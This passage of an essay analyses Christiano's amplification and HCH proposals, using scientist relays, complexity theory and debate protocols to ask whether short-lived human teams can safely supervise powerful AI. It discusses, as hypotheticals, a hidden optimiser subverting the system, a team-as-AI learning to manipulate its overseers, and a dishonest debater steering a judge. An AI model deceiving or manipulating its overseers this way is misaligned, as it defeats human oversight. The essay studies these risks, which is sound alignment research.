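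The reader who raised selection bias suggested that scholars who each know two branches could carry results between them. The number of scholars needed would grow with the square of the number of branches. Fifty branches make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. A team of 100,000 could assign someone to look for connections within every pair and every group of three, but it would have too few people if important findings made sense only to someone who knew four branches.

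### Scientists who only rewrite

A large team could also assign most of its people to rewriting the notes, as the alchemists do. Suppose three rewriters follow each researcher, and each halves the time it takes to absorb the newest work. Then d falls from 0.1 to 0.0125, and the ceiling rises from 400 hours to 3,200. About 78 researchers, with 234 rewriters, can then match the one scientist's year. Together they use 312 weeks of labour, a little over six times the scientist's 50. If all 312 people did research with the original notes, they could not get past 400 hours.

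The rewriters have to start early because they must understand the project too, and once it contains 400 hours of unimproved notes, reading them takes a rewriter's whole week. Suppose the rewriters keep up from the beginning. When the project is close to 2,000 hours, a rewriter then needs about 25 hours to read the older notes and an hour and a half to read the newest work, which leaves her more than 13 hours to improve it.

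It is harder to justify the assumption that rewriters can halve the reading time three times over, whatever the material. A project is likely to contain some work that people can summarise in a line and some that a newcomer has to think through again. Suppose that 95 per cent of the hours of work can be absorbed in a thousandth of the time they took, and the other 5 per cent in half the time. The average d is then about 0.026, and the relay stalls at about 1,540 hours. Even if rewriters cut the reading time for the easy 95 per cent to nothing, the relay would still stall at 1,600 hours. To reach 2,000, they would have to shorten the reading time for the difficult 5 per cent, which is about 100 hours of a year's work.

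## The case that shorter lives leave nobody who understands the result

A team of scientists who each work for a week might match the output of one scientist working for a year and still be unfit to supervise AI systems, because none of them could understand the result.

The reader who trusted week-long scientists took roughly this view of shorter lives. He was apparently Alex Zhu, because Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) makes the same comparison of the team's members to transistors and ants. Christiano endorsed this guide to the plan as a reasonable account of his views. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Zhu gave a smaller example than his trillion scientists. He thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week unless they became human transistors.

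Ten million times ten minutes is about 42,000 working weeks, so this team has a labour ratio of 42,000, about twenty times the ratio in Christiano's question. Each member would have to add only a seventieth of a second's worth of progress. Zhu didn't deny that they could produce the result, since clerks who follow simple rules can carry out any computation, but he worried that the team members would have to become such clerks to do it.

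### Zhu's argument step by step

Zhu gave his reasons over several comments. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A hard scientific problem takes at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, however a team divides it, because new discoveries build on earlier ones.
2. If newcomers can learn the results so far and still have time left, people who understand the work take each new step.
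3. If newcomers cannot, the reasoning has to happen in the organisation. Its members follow local rules and pass messages, and together they run what Zhu called a virtual machine.
4. A virtual machine that can do a year of scientific reasoning is a general AI, and it may pursue aims that nobody gave it. To make it safe, people would already have to know how to build a safe general AI.
5. A well-meaning team must therefore either leave the problem unsolved or run a machine whose aims it cannot check.

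He thought the second step could be done in a week but not in half an hour. He hadn't considered the ten-minute figure carefully and said he might revise it, but he was even more doubtful about two minutes.

The second and third steps overlook many intermediate cases. A commenter who signed as Eli pointed out that ordinary companies achieve things no employee could, and that they misbehave only moderately. Their executives have a rough picture of the whole and rely on managers to watch the details, while a small team can do only limited damage. This seems right about companies, but their executives have usually had years to form that picture. If the head of a ten-minute organisation spent all her time reading about what it was doing, at 250 words a minute, she would get through 2,500 words and have no time to ask questions.

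### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky had a similar objection to lives of one day. He asked Christiano what the enormous team would look like in practice, before training compressed it into a network. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

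The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who reads only English sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and copies out the reply the rules prescribe. The replies are fluent, although he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle used the example to argue that following a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man does not, and he concludes that the man's own preferences need not affect the replies. If a note asks what he would like for dinner, the rules may have him order duck even if he is a vegetarian.

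Yudkowsky thinks a person's goodness affects only what the person understands. He imagines kind and moral people operating a large computing machine by hand, free to write a different symbol whenever they think it right. They still couldn't steer the machine, because they wouldn't know which symbol would prevent harm.

### Inventing a method that needs calculus

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a team of this kind could not do, and Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation. In his example, the workers are clever but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and their single day is only long enough for them to understand algebra. He asked how they could ever invent the method without blindly operating a machine that runs a general AI. He admitted that the example was slightly obsolete, since nobody used the method any more, but he wanted one without a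 simple everyday metaphor.

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its error is small. The simplest method works out the slope of the error for each weight and takes a step downhill. This is slow when the error is steep in one direction and gentle in another. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is 50x² + y²/2. The steps must be short enough not to overshoot in x, so each one removes less than 2 per cent of the remaining distance in y. Bringing y down to a hundredth of its starting value takes more than 200 steps. A method that also uses the curvature, meaning how fast the slopes change, can move by a different amount in each direction and here reaches the bottom in one step.

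A table called the Hessian describes the curvature in full. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table out. In one version, the program moves all the weights a tiny distance in some direction and compares the slopes before and after. The change in slopes shows how the curvature acts in that direction, and a standard procedure called conjugate gradients can find a good step from a modest number of such comparisons.

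Acceleration is a fair metaphor for a second derivative, as Yudkowsky says, but it doesn't show how to avoid writing out a trillion numbers. The inventor has to see that curvature in a million dimensions is a rule for turning a direction into a change of slope, and that the rule can be applied without writing it down. Somebody who doesn't know calculus could repeat that sentence but couldn't use it to design anything. For example, she wouldn't know what to do in a region where the error curves downwards and there is no minimum to find.

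Carrying out the method is much easier. At x = 1 and y = 100, both slopes are 100. After each weight increases by 0.01, they are 101 and 100.01. A clerk who knows only arithmetic can find the two curvatures, 100 and 1, by subtracting the old slopes from the new ones and dividing by 0.01. The arithmetic is the same whether the network will detect tumours or design nerve agents, so she cannot tell which it is for. Yudkowsky's comparison was with an immortal dog trained to operate a computing machine.

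This doesn't directly apply to Christiano's week-long scientists, who arrive already trained. Somebody who knows calculus well might find the main idea within a week. But some concepts probably take even a trained scientist longer than a week to learn, and nobody on the team could then understand a result that depends on them.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses the closely related question of how people who don't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu answers that the knowledge would accumulate in a shared external memory, and the people would act as workers for a larger system, like ants in a colony. He adds that he is still somewhat confused about the details. This might get the rocket built, but Yudkowsky's point that the workers wouldn't understand it would still hold.

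### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, and said that his case had never depended on such a guarantee. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, where some process in the system searches or selects for something its operators do not want, and not simply from people joining together. He hoped to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat.

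Zhu's FAQ gives an example of how a harmful pressure can enter the work. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of workers proposes raising the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know why more views are wanted, competently raises the number by counting every view three times. Nobody meant any harm, and the pressure is easy to identify, as Christiano would expect. But it could do damage only because the second group didn't understand the purpose of its work, which is Yudkowsky's complaint.

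One commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure, when even ordinary employees have interests of their own. He replied that removing it was a goal he had not achieved. He was still struggling with several pressures, including people's deliberate efforts to compete and ideas that spread through the team because they are good at spreading. Yudkowsky added that the team as a whole might become a clever search for whatever wins its members' approval, and would then probably learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put his plan back where it started.

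He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can decompose intellectual work, and he hoped experiments would settle it. Machine learning in 2018 was far from able to invent new algorithms, so he asked for simpler tasks on which the two of them would predict different results. They did not agree on one in the published exchange. Even a correct answer would not have settled the disagreement, because a team of people acting as transistors could also produce it.

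Christiano's reply to the fourth step of Zhu's argument was that a team can divide the checking too. If a theory that nobody fully understands contains a hidden optimiser, the optimiser has to think about how to subvert the system. People may be able to recognise that thinking by examining it in parts, even if they can't understand the rest of the theory. An auditor can discover that money is leaving a chemical plant without knowing any chemistry. But the auditor knows what a suspicious payment looks like, and the clerk with her slopes has nothing comparable to look for. Christiano regarded the matter as open. The FAQ's list of the plan's most important unsolved problems, which Zhu attributes to him, includes whether people can safely decompose every task they care about without building a general AI out of human transistors.

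Two other commenters in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* considered what follows if the workers don't need to understand anything. One thought that safety would then come from somebody having carefully planned how each worker should act. The simplex method is safe in this way because mathematicians have proved that it works. The other said that the workers' good intentions become irrelevant as long as they do their duty, and that choosing the right procedure seems just as hard as the original alignment problem. I find this hard to dispute for open-ended research, since nobody has a comparable proof about how to do science.

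### When each person sees fewer than 100 bits

Christiano also considered a version of the plan in which the workers are meant to act like transistors. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calls this low-bandwidth oversight and says its purpose is security. A long message could corrupt its reader through blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, and the reader could pass it on to others. If workers can receive only a limited set of messages, the designers can try to check beforehand that none is harmful.

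According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. A message from the smaller set carries about 27 bits, or two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and one from the larger set carries about 100 bits, or seven words. Workers are allowed to forward longer material to one another, but not to look at it.

Somebody could write down in advance how a person would respond to each of the 10⁸ messages and replace the person with the list. At a minute per entry, this would take 833 working years, so a thousand people could finish it in ten months. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that copies of such a list could do a task should also doubt that people under this limit could. If lists replaced the people, no member of the team would understand the project, and all the understanding would have to come from those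 who wrote the list.

Christiano gave image recognition as a reason for optimism. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might claim it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a team could follow the same steps in reverse to recognise the cat. Three rounds are very little evidence, and the honest debater, unlike the team, could see the whole picture and so already knew which claims to make.

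I think this scheme differs in kind from ten-minute lives, though Zhu saw no such difference. Somebody can read 2,500 words in ten minutes. Saunders estimates that 38 words of typical English carry about 100 bits, so 2,500 words carry about 6,600. Nobody could list the responses to every such text, so a ten-minute worker still has to use her own judgment. She may notice that a question makes no sense, or that the work seems to serve a bad purpose. She may also fall for a clever argument. Shorter messages protect workers from manipulation but leave them understanding less, so fixing Christiano's security problem this way makes Zhu's problem worse.

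Saunders himself became more nervous about the plan after working through the low-bandwidth version. People translate a sentence partly using knowledge they cannot state, and they can use that knowledge only when they see enough of the sentence. Under the limit, they would first have to make their reasoning explicit, and the AI would learn from this explicit reasoning. He thought this was quite different from an AI learning to reason by imitating people.

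### Whether the threshold is a length of time

Zhu's guess about catching up fits badly with his doubts about scientists who work ten minutes each. Under the catch-up model, the guess implies that these scientists could carry a project through about ten weeks of work, yet he thought they could not match even one week. He can avoid this conflict if each scientist needs more than nine minutes to get started, which is plausible for a research problem. The threshold depends on the field, though. A strong chess player can often make sense of an unfamiliar position in well under nine minutes, so ten minutes might be plenty for chess problems.

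It also depends on what people know when they arrive. Yudkowsky's workers have to spend their day learning algebra, while mathematicians could spend it on the method itself. In the FAQ, Zhu argues that ignorance at the start would not stop someone who never died. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes the work take a hundred times longer. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The multipliers are guesses, but on this view Yudkowsky's workers fail because their lives are too short.

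The threshold also rises as a project grows. Zhu thought it plausible that teams of scientists working a week each could reproduce any human progress, which would therefore require explanations to keep improving as fast as results accumulate.

### Checking the scientist who had a year

In Zhu's argument, reasoning is safe once it fits in one person's head, but nobody else can inspect it there. After a year on a project, a scientist may no longer be able to list the reasons for her judgments. Her supervisor can question her and compare her predictions with what happens, but otherwise has to rely on her honesty.

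The FAQ suggests treating AI systems much as a meticulous boss treats an employee, grilling them about a report and using random audits with severe penalties to discourage lying. In it, Zhu says nothing guarantees that the answers reflect the actual reasoning, though he expects honesty to be the easiest way to pass scrutiny. He also accepts that a well-meaning assistant could lead somebody to a terrible conclusion by steps that each look acceptable, and says a very capable human assistant could do the same.

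A well-intentioned scientist with a year to work can notice that a project is heading somewhere harmful and stop it, which the members of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy cannot do. But an outsider can verify her work only if her reasons are in a form that other people can follow. Week-long scientists may do better here, because each has to leave an account from which a competent stranger can continue. Over a working year, about fifty people have a chance to find a gap in the reasoning, although none of them is likely to question an assumption they all share. Ten-minute lives would mean 12,000 handovers in the same year, but each successor would have time to check only whether she could follow the instructions, not whether they made sense.

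## What complexity theory proves about work done through limited memory

Complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how much time, memory and communication a computation needs. Some of its results concern workers who each know little and pass on little, as the scientists in a relay might.

### A computer made of clerks

Suppose twenty clerks sit in a row, each with a card that shows 0 or 1, so that the cards together show a binary number. To add one, somebody hands a token to the clerk at the right-hand end. A clerk who gets the token and has a 0 turns the card to 1 and puts the token away. A clerk who gets it and has a 1 turns the card to 0 and passes the token left. The row can count to 1,048,575 this way, although no clerk ever knows more than one digit. A replacement needs only the card and the two rules, and can take over in seconds.

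With a longer list of rules, a row of clerks can run any computer program that fits on the cards. If 100,000 clerks each remember one typed character, together they hold 100 kilobytes, more than a Commodore 64 home computer did in the 1980s. If a scientist's reasoning is itself a computation, enough clerks could reproduce her whole year. So the two sides don't need to argue about whether short-lived workers could match her in principle, and Zhu, who worried about human transistors, accepted that they could. But this argument assumes the program already exists, and it doesn't establish how much the workers have to pass on or how much longer the work takes when they pass on less.

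### A summary written before the question

Suppose a scientist ends her week with a million yes-or-no results, none of which can be predicted from the others. She leaves a single message for her successor, who will need one of the results, but the scientist doesn't know which one. Computer scientists call this problem INDEX. Alice holds n bits and sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then give the value of the bit at a position Alice didn't know when she wrote the message.

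If Bob must always be right, the message needs n bits. If Alice sent the same message for two strings that differ at, say, position 12, Bob would give the same answer about that position for both, and one of his answers would be wrong. Each of the 2ⁿ possible strings therefore needs its own message, but a fixed-length message shorter than n bits has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible values.

Allowing Bob some mistakes shortens the message less than one might expect. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) includes a short proof. If Bob is wrong with probability e, his remaining uncertainty about each result is at most

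H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, so the message must carry at least n(1 − H(e)) bits. For a million results, that is about 919,000 bits if Bob may be wrong once in a hundred times. Even if he may be wrong once in three times, the message needs about 82,000 bits.

The problem is hard because Alice must write before she knows what Bob will ask. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), point out that it becomes trivial if Bob can write first. With a million results, he needs 20 bits to name a position, and Alice needs one to reply. One bit from Alice would also be enough if she knew that Bob would only ask whether the number of yes results was even.

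The same bound applies to a single computer program with a small memory. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) describes how Alice can run the program on the first part of the data and send Bob the contents of its memory, so that Bob can continue from there. A relay of scientists resembles this because the predecessor has left and her notes are the only message. HCH can avoid the bound, but only by repeating work. A worker in the tree who has a new question can ask a fresh copy to go through the material again with that question in mind.

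Even in a relay, the bound applies to the length of the notes, not the time a newcomer spends reading them. If Bob knows which entry he needs, he can skip nearly all of a million-bit archive. Work with wide state is harder because he may need many entries at once without knowing which.

### A relay that passes on one of five numbers

To find out whether most of 1,000 people voted yes, a clerk would normally keep a running total, which takes ten bits of memory. The task looks impossible for a relay of clerks who each see one vote and can pass on only a number from 1 to 5. *Barrington's Theorem* (Viola and Zhou, 2009) says researchers conjectured that, for any relay with a fixed number of possible messages, the number of steps needed to decide a majority vote would grow faster than any fixed power of the number of voters.

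David Barrington began his doctoral research by trying to extend a proof that relays with only two possible messages have limits of this kind, as he recalls in *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (2019). He ended up proving that relays with five possible messages do not have those limits. *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986) shows that such relays, if of polynomial length, can compute exactly the functions in a class called NC1.

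NC1 is a class of questions defined in terms of circuits. A circuit passes yes-or-no inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which takes at most two inputs. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A question is in NC1 if circuits can answer it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs, n, and a depth that grows only in proportion to log n. One example is whether more than half of the inputs are yes.

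Barrington's construction is easiest to follow for a single AND gate, which asks whether x and y are both yes. Four clerks take turns. The first receives the number 1, and each clerk looks at one input. If the input is no, the clerk passes the number on unchanged. If it is yes, the clerk replaces the number according to this table:

| Clerk | Looks at | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes |
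|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | y | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | x | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | y | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If x and y are both yes, the number goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. If only x is yes, the first clerk changes 1 to 2 and the third changes it back. If only y is yes, the second changes 1 to 3 and the fourth changes it back. The relay therefore ends at 3 when both are yes and at 1 otherwise.

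For a bigger circuit, a whole relay replaces each clerk. NOT gates add no steps, and AND and NOT gates together can replace OR gates. Each layer of gates makes the relay at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d steps. A circuit of depth ten can combine up to 1,024 inputs and needs at most 1,048,576 steps. The construction depends on a property of the ways of rearranging five objects, and no similar construction works with four.

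The clerks pass on only about 2.3 bits at a time, but the relay uses much more information than that. The original inputs remain available, and the clerks look at them repeatedly. Each clerk also needs to know their place in the schedule, which takes 20 bits when there are a million steps. Most importantly, somebody who knows the entire circuit has to write the schedule before the first clerk starts. She doesn't need to know the inputs, but she must know exactly how to get from any possible inputs to the answer. The clerks can't correct her if she is wrong, because they can't judge how the calculation is going from a number between 1 and 5.

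A laboratory could use such a relay to evaluate a formula it already has. But someone planning a research project this way would have to decide in advance what each later scientist should do after every possible combination of findings, which would require most of the understanding the project was meant to produce.

### Saving memory by doing the work again

Barrington's theorem applies to calculations with shallow circuits, in which much of the work can happen in parallel. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) covers long calculations in general, including those in which each step may depend on the one before. It proves that a computer can reproduce any calculation of t steps with memory of order √(t log t). The best earlier method, from 1975, needed memory of order t/log t. Williams found the result very surprising because researchers had apparently believed for decades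 that such a large saving was impossible.

Suppose a calculation takes one step per second for a working year of 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million steps. Ignoring constant factors, the old method needs about 316,000 bits of memory and the new one about 12,800. By Saunders's estimate for typical English, notes of about 4,900 words could hold 12,800 bits, and a newcomer could read them in twenty minutes.

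The method cuts the calculation into blocks of b steps. To compute the last block, the computer needs the results of a few earlier blocks, each of which depends on a few blocks before it. It doesn't store these results for later use, so it may recompute the same early block many times. Ordinary recursion would still save no memory, because the computer would have to keep about b bits of partial results at each of t/b levels, or t bits in all. Williams instead used a procedure by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same b bits of working memory at every level and adds only about log b bits per level. The total is then of order b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is near √(t log t).

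This takes far more time, because evaluating a block once takes a number of steps exponential in b. If b is 12,800 and the constants are one, the number of steps has more than 3,850 digits. The 100,000 scientists in Christiano's question have 14.4 billion working seconds between them, an eleven-digit number. Williams leaves open whether the same memory could be saved with a smaller increase in time, so the theorem doesn't show that working from short notes must take this long.

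The theorem also covers only certain machines. Williams proved it for multitape Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on several tapes and move one cell at a time. He doesn't know how to extend it to every machine that can jump straight to any item in its memory, unless somebody can work out in advance which items it will consult. A scientist who sees something in October that reminds her of a failed experiment in March is more like the machines the theorem doesn't cover. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that work must have a large state because it takes a long time.

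### What idealised debate and HCH can solve

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the length. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time.

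Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used these classes to describe how far supervision by debate might reach beyond the supervisor's own ability. In a debate, two AI models take turns arguing about the answer to a question, and a human judge decides who was right. Their mathematical model replaces the human with a polynomial-time program and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. The judge can then reach the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

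For example, suppose Alice states how a million-step simulation ends and what its state was halfway through. If she has lied about the end, Bob can name the half that contains a mistake, and Alice must then give the state at the midpoint of that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can do a calculation, the judge of a debate about it needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates that is about 33 bits, and Christiano thought his claim about scientists might fail below 100. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge looks at that gate and its two inputs. But Bob has to find the mistake among a billion gates. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited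 ability and that the honest one plays optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the honest debater needs only a limited amount of computing time. In both cases, a judge with little time can supervise a long calculation, but the debaters still have to know enough of it to argue about it.

HCH is closer to Christiano's question because copies of one person do all the work. Irving and colleagues also matched amplification with PSPACE, since trees of questions with polynomial depth are another way to define that class. Evan Hubinger's proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses what is in effect a relay, in which each person receives the complete state of the calculation, carries out one step and asks a copy to continue. This works only if every person can read the complete state.

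*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), published about a week later, removed this requirement. Each question is now about only a small part of the state at one moment, and the person answers it by asking a few questions about the moment before. This is an extreme version of Christiano's suggestion to spread the state over many people. The questions stay short because a 13-digit number can name the trillionth step. The proof shows that HCH can solve every problem in EXP, even if people exchange only ordinary text.

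Hubinger calls this version weak HCH. In strong HCH, people can also exchange pointers, which are links to texts of any length. A person can pass on a pointer without reading the whole text. Strong HCH can solve every yes-or-no problem that some computer program is guaranteed to solve eventually. It is like a relay that has an unlimited archive and can always find the right page.

These proofs assume that the person can carry out any polynomial-time procedure without error, that training has made the model perfect, and that the model answers instantly. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, no real model could be perfect in the sense the proofs require, and safety arguments about perfect models would not apply to real ones. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would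 happen with perfect training. That seems a good reason to study the proofs, but it doesn't make a perfect model available. The objection is particularly strong for EXP, because mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXP lie outside P.

### The price of unrolling

Christiano was willing to have branches redo one another's work instead of communicating. He called this unrolling the computation, and it depends on the same assumption that answers take no work to obtain.

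Suppose that one group on the uploading project studies images and another studies electrical recordings. Each week, both revise their conclusions after seeing what the other concluded the week before. To find the image group's conclusion in week 20, a worker needs both groups' conclusions from week 19. Each of those needs both from week 18, and so on. If nobody stores any conclusions, the total number of runs is

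1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

With a shared notebook, each group does each week's work once, for a total of 40 runs. In general, k rounds take about 2^k runs without shared memory and 2k with it. Each run is a week of work, so the unrolled project needs more than ten times the labour in Christiano's question. With ten groups that all consult one another, 20 rounds would take about 10¹⁹ runs without a notebook and 200 with one.

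Christiano is right that the two procedures give the same answer, as long as every repetition of a run gives the same result. But in the unrolled project, people carry out the first week's work 524,288 times, and some of them will probably reach different conclusions from the same data. A later worker could then receive two reports based on conflicting versions of the earlier work. Engineers can avoid this with a model by fixing its random choices, so that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

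Distillation can also remove the repetition, as Christiano expected, because the example has only 40 different conclusions. A network that has learned to output each of them in a single call can replace the notebook, so the million runs are no longer needed.

To do this, the network must be able to reach week 20's conclusion without working through the earlier weeks. Some calculations may have no such shortcut, and a network that does a fixed amount of work per call would then have to guess. The engineers could let it work through the weeks in order and save each conclusion, but then they would have built the notebook. Unrolling therefore proves that direct links between branches are unnecessary in principle. Whether doing without them is practical depends on what the network can learn, which the unrolling argument doesn't establish.

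### Readers, mistakes and real problems

In these theorems, reading a polynomial amount of text counts as easy. But at 250 words a minute, a scientist would need 200 hours to read a project state of three million words, and one who works for a week has only 40. One commenter on Hubinger's proofs remarked that complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class of hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

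Irving and colleagues considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory, debate with such a judge can still solve any problem in PSPACE if each statement has polynomial size. They suspected that real people would be weaker judges under this limit or make more mistakes.

Even rare mistakes can spoil a long relay. If each clerk in a Barrington relay of 1,048,576 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping, the chance that nobody slips is only about 35 per cent. Every rule in the relay turns different numbers into different numbers, so a single slip always makes the final number wrong. If three clerks did each step and the majority decided, independent slips would spoil only about three relays in a million, but voting would not correct mistakes that the clerks share. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes systematic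 human error as a major problem for debate and lists ways of coping with it among its open research questions.

Real research may be easier than the worst cases in the theorems. The INDEX bound assumes a million unrelated results, whereas the laws of motion and a few starting values can reproduce nearly all of an astronomer's table of a million planetary positions. A successor who has them can answer questions that nobody thought of when the notes were written. Early in a project, however, the scientists may not have found any law, and their results may be as hard to summarise as random bits.

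Research may also be harder than the problems the theorems cover. The halving method works for a simulation in which each step has only one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that if the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and checking any single step won't expose the lie. Something similar could happen in a relay of scientists if each makes a defensible judgment about noisy data and all the judgments favor the same conclusion.

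The theorems also assume that the state is already written as a string of symbols, but much of a scientist's state may not be in that form.

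## Which kinds of understanding can be written down

Longer notes don't help with knowledge that its holder cannot write down. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano challenged his critics to name knowledge that a group cannot divide among its members. His test was whether many short-lived people could answer the questions that one long-lived person could answer with that knowledge.

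The test counts only answers, so a critic has to find a question that the group would get wrong or never finish.

### Formal knowledge

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky's example when the question last came up was calculus. Christiano replied that calculus can be shared out like anything else people can formalise. He thought that intuition lets a person quickly reach conclusions that would take much longer to derive from the formal rules, and that amplification works well in exactly this case.

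Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fence for a rectangular pen. Someone with a feel for such problems says at once that a square pen has the largest area. Someone who knows only the rules writes the area as x(20 − x), finds that its slope is 20 − 2x, and sets the slope to zero to get sides of 10 metres. The second person needs a page of instructions and a few minutes, but gets the same answer.

On harder problems, the rules don't determine which one to apply next. Suppose a proof takes five steps, 30 rules could apply at each step, and trying one complete sequence takes a minute. There are 30⁵ = 24.3 million sequences, and trying them all takes 10,125 working weeks, about a tenth of the time Christiano's team has. For a six-step proof, the search takes 303,750 weeks, about three times what the team has. A mathematician with good intuition might find either proof in an afternoon. Distillation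 could supply that intuition if a network learned from short proofs which rules look promising, as AlphaGo learned which moves do. Christiano is right that the formal rules lead to the same conclusions, but on long problems the team still needs a source of intuition.

Formal statements also leave out how to apply them. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that someone who knows that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory of mechanics until they also see how it applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise similar cases. Naur thinks nobody can express this kind of similarity as criteria, just as nobody can for similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

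Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, finds the same gap in school algebra. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he points out that a pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint pen, and on any day of the week, but that a capital X sometimes means something else. A list of such conventions would grow until it resembled a list of every past use of x, and the pupil still couldn't use it to interpret a new case.

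Scientists who join for a week already know how to use x, and any physicist can recognise a pendulum. In established fields, shared training supplies what the formal statements omit, so Christiano's answer holds up well. It is weaker for concepts the project has invented, because no newcomer has practised using them.

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* lists several ways to think about a derivative, including as a slope, as a speed, and as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. These agree formally, but a mathematician who thinks of a derivative in one way may see a next step that another would miss. Thurston recalled that his early papers on foliations, which divide a space into layers, depended on readers who already shared certain background and insights. The published proofs alone were not enough for outsiders to continue the work.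 Other mathematicians soon left the field, and he thought the style of the papers was part of the reason.

### Flashes of insight

Calculus and Hessian-free optimisation are easy to write down now that somebody has invented them. Christiano's search through many human suggestions was meant to produce such inventions. But if recognising a good suggestion also takes a flash of insight, the judges need their own search, the results of that search need judging too, and the process might never end.

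Christiano expected the process to end because judging a suggestion should require only easier searches than finding it. Suppose the main search covers 10,000 suggestions. To judge each one, people search through 100 simpler suggestions, and to judge each of those, they look at ten cases that anyone can decide. The team then makes 10,000 × 100 × 10 = 10 million simple decisions, which take about 4,200 working weeks at a minute each. If judging a suggestion were as hard as finding it, every level would multiply the work by 10,000 and the team would never reach a simple case.

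His argument covers only judging whether an idea is dangerous. He argued that, to find out whether a theory contains a hidden optimiser, the judges need only the kinds of search that the optimiser itself uses to make sense of the world. This doesn't show that judging whether an idea is good is easier than having it. Collins describes a case in which experts misjudged an idea. Others had assured the inventors of the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, that the principle could not possibly work. The inventors built one anyway, and a journal then rejected their first article because the referee found it not particularly interesting.

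Building a working laser proves that it can work, so a team that can build things can test an idea more reliably than a referee can judge it. The team still has to find a design, and picking at random, as Christiano suggested, works if a fair share of the possibilities succeed. If a device has three settings and each must be right to within a hundredth of its range, one random attempt in a million succeeds. With ten such settings, one in 10²⁰ does. The team can find such rare solutions only if near misses work slightly better than other failures, so that it can adjust the settings step by step.

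### Skills trained into one brain

Christiano credited another objection to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on his plans, and called it a tight impossibility argument. A skill learned through long practice is stored in the connections of a person's brain, and it may work only on the kind of input they practised on. A radiologist who has studied thousands of chest scans may spot a tumour at once on a complete scan, but have nothing useful to say about a square centimetre of it. If so, no series of short questions can extract the skill. In science, Christiano added, the input might be an entire hypothesis that one person has to hold in their head.

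Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had explained in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) why the radiologist can't simply write the skill down. He distinguished between being aware of something by attending to it and being aware of it by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small movements to stay upright, and rides worse when trying to attend to each movement. Similarly, people recognise a face by relying on features they usually can't list.

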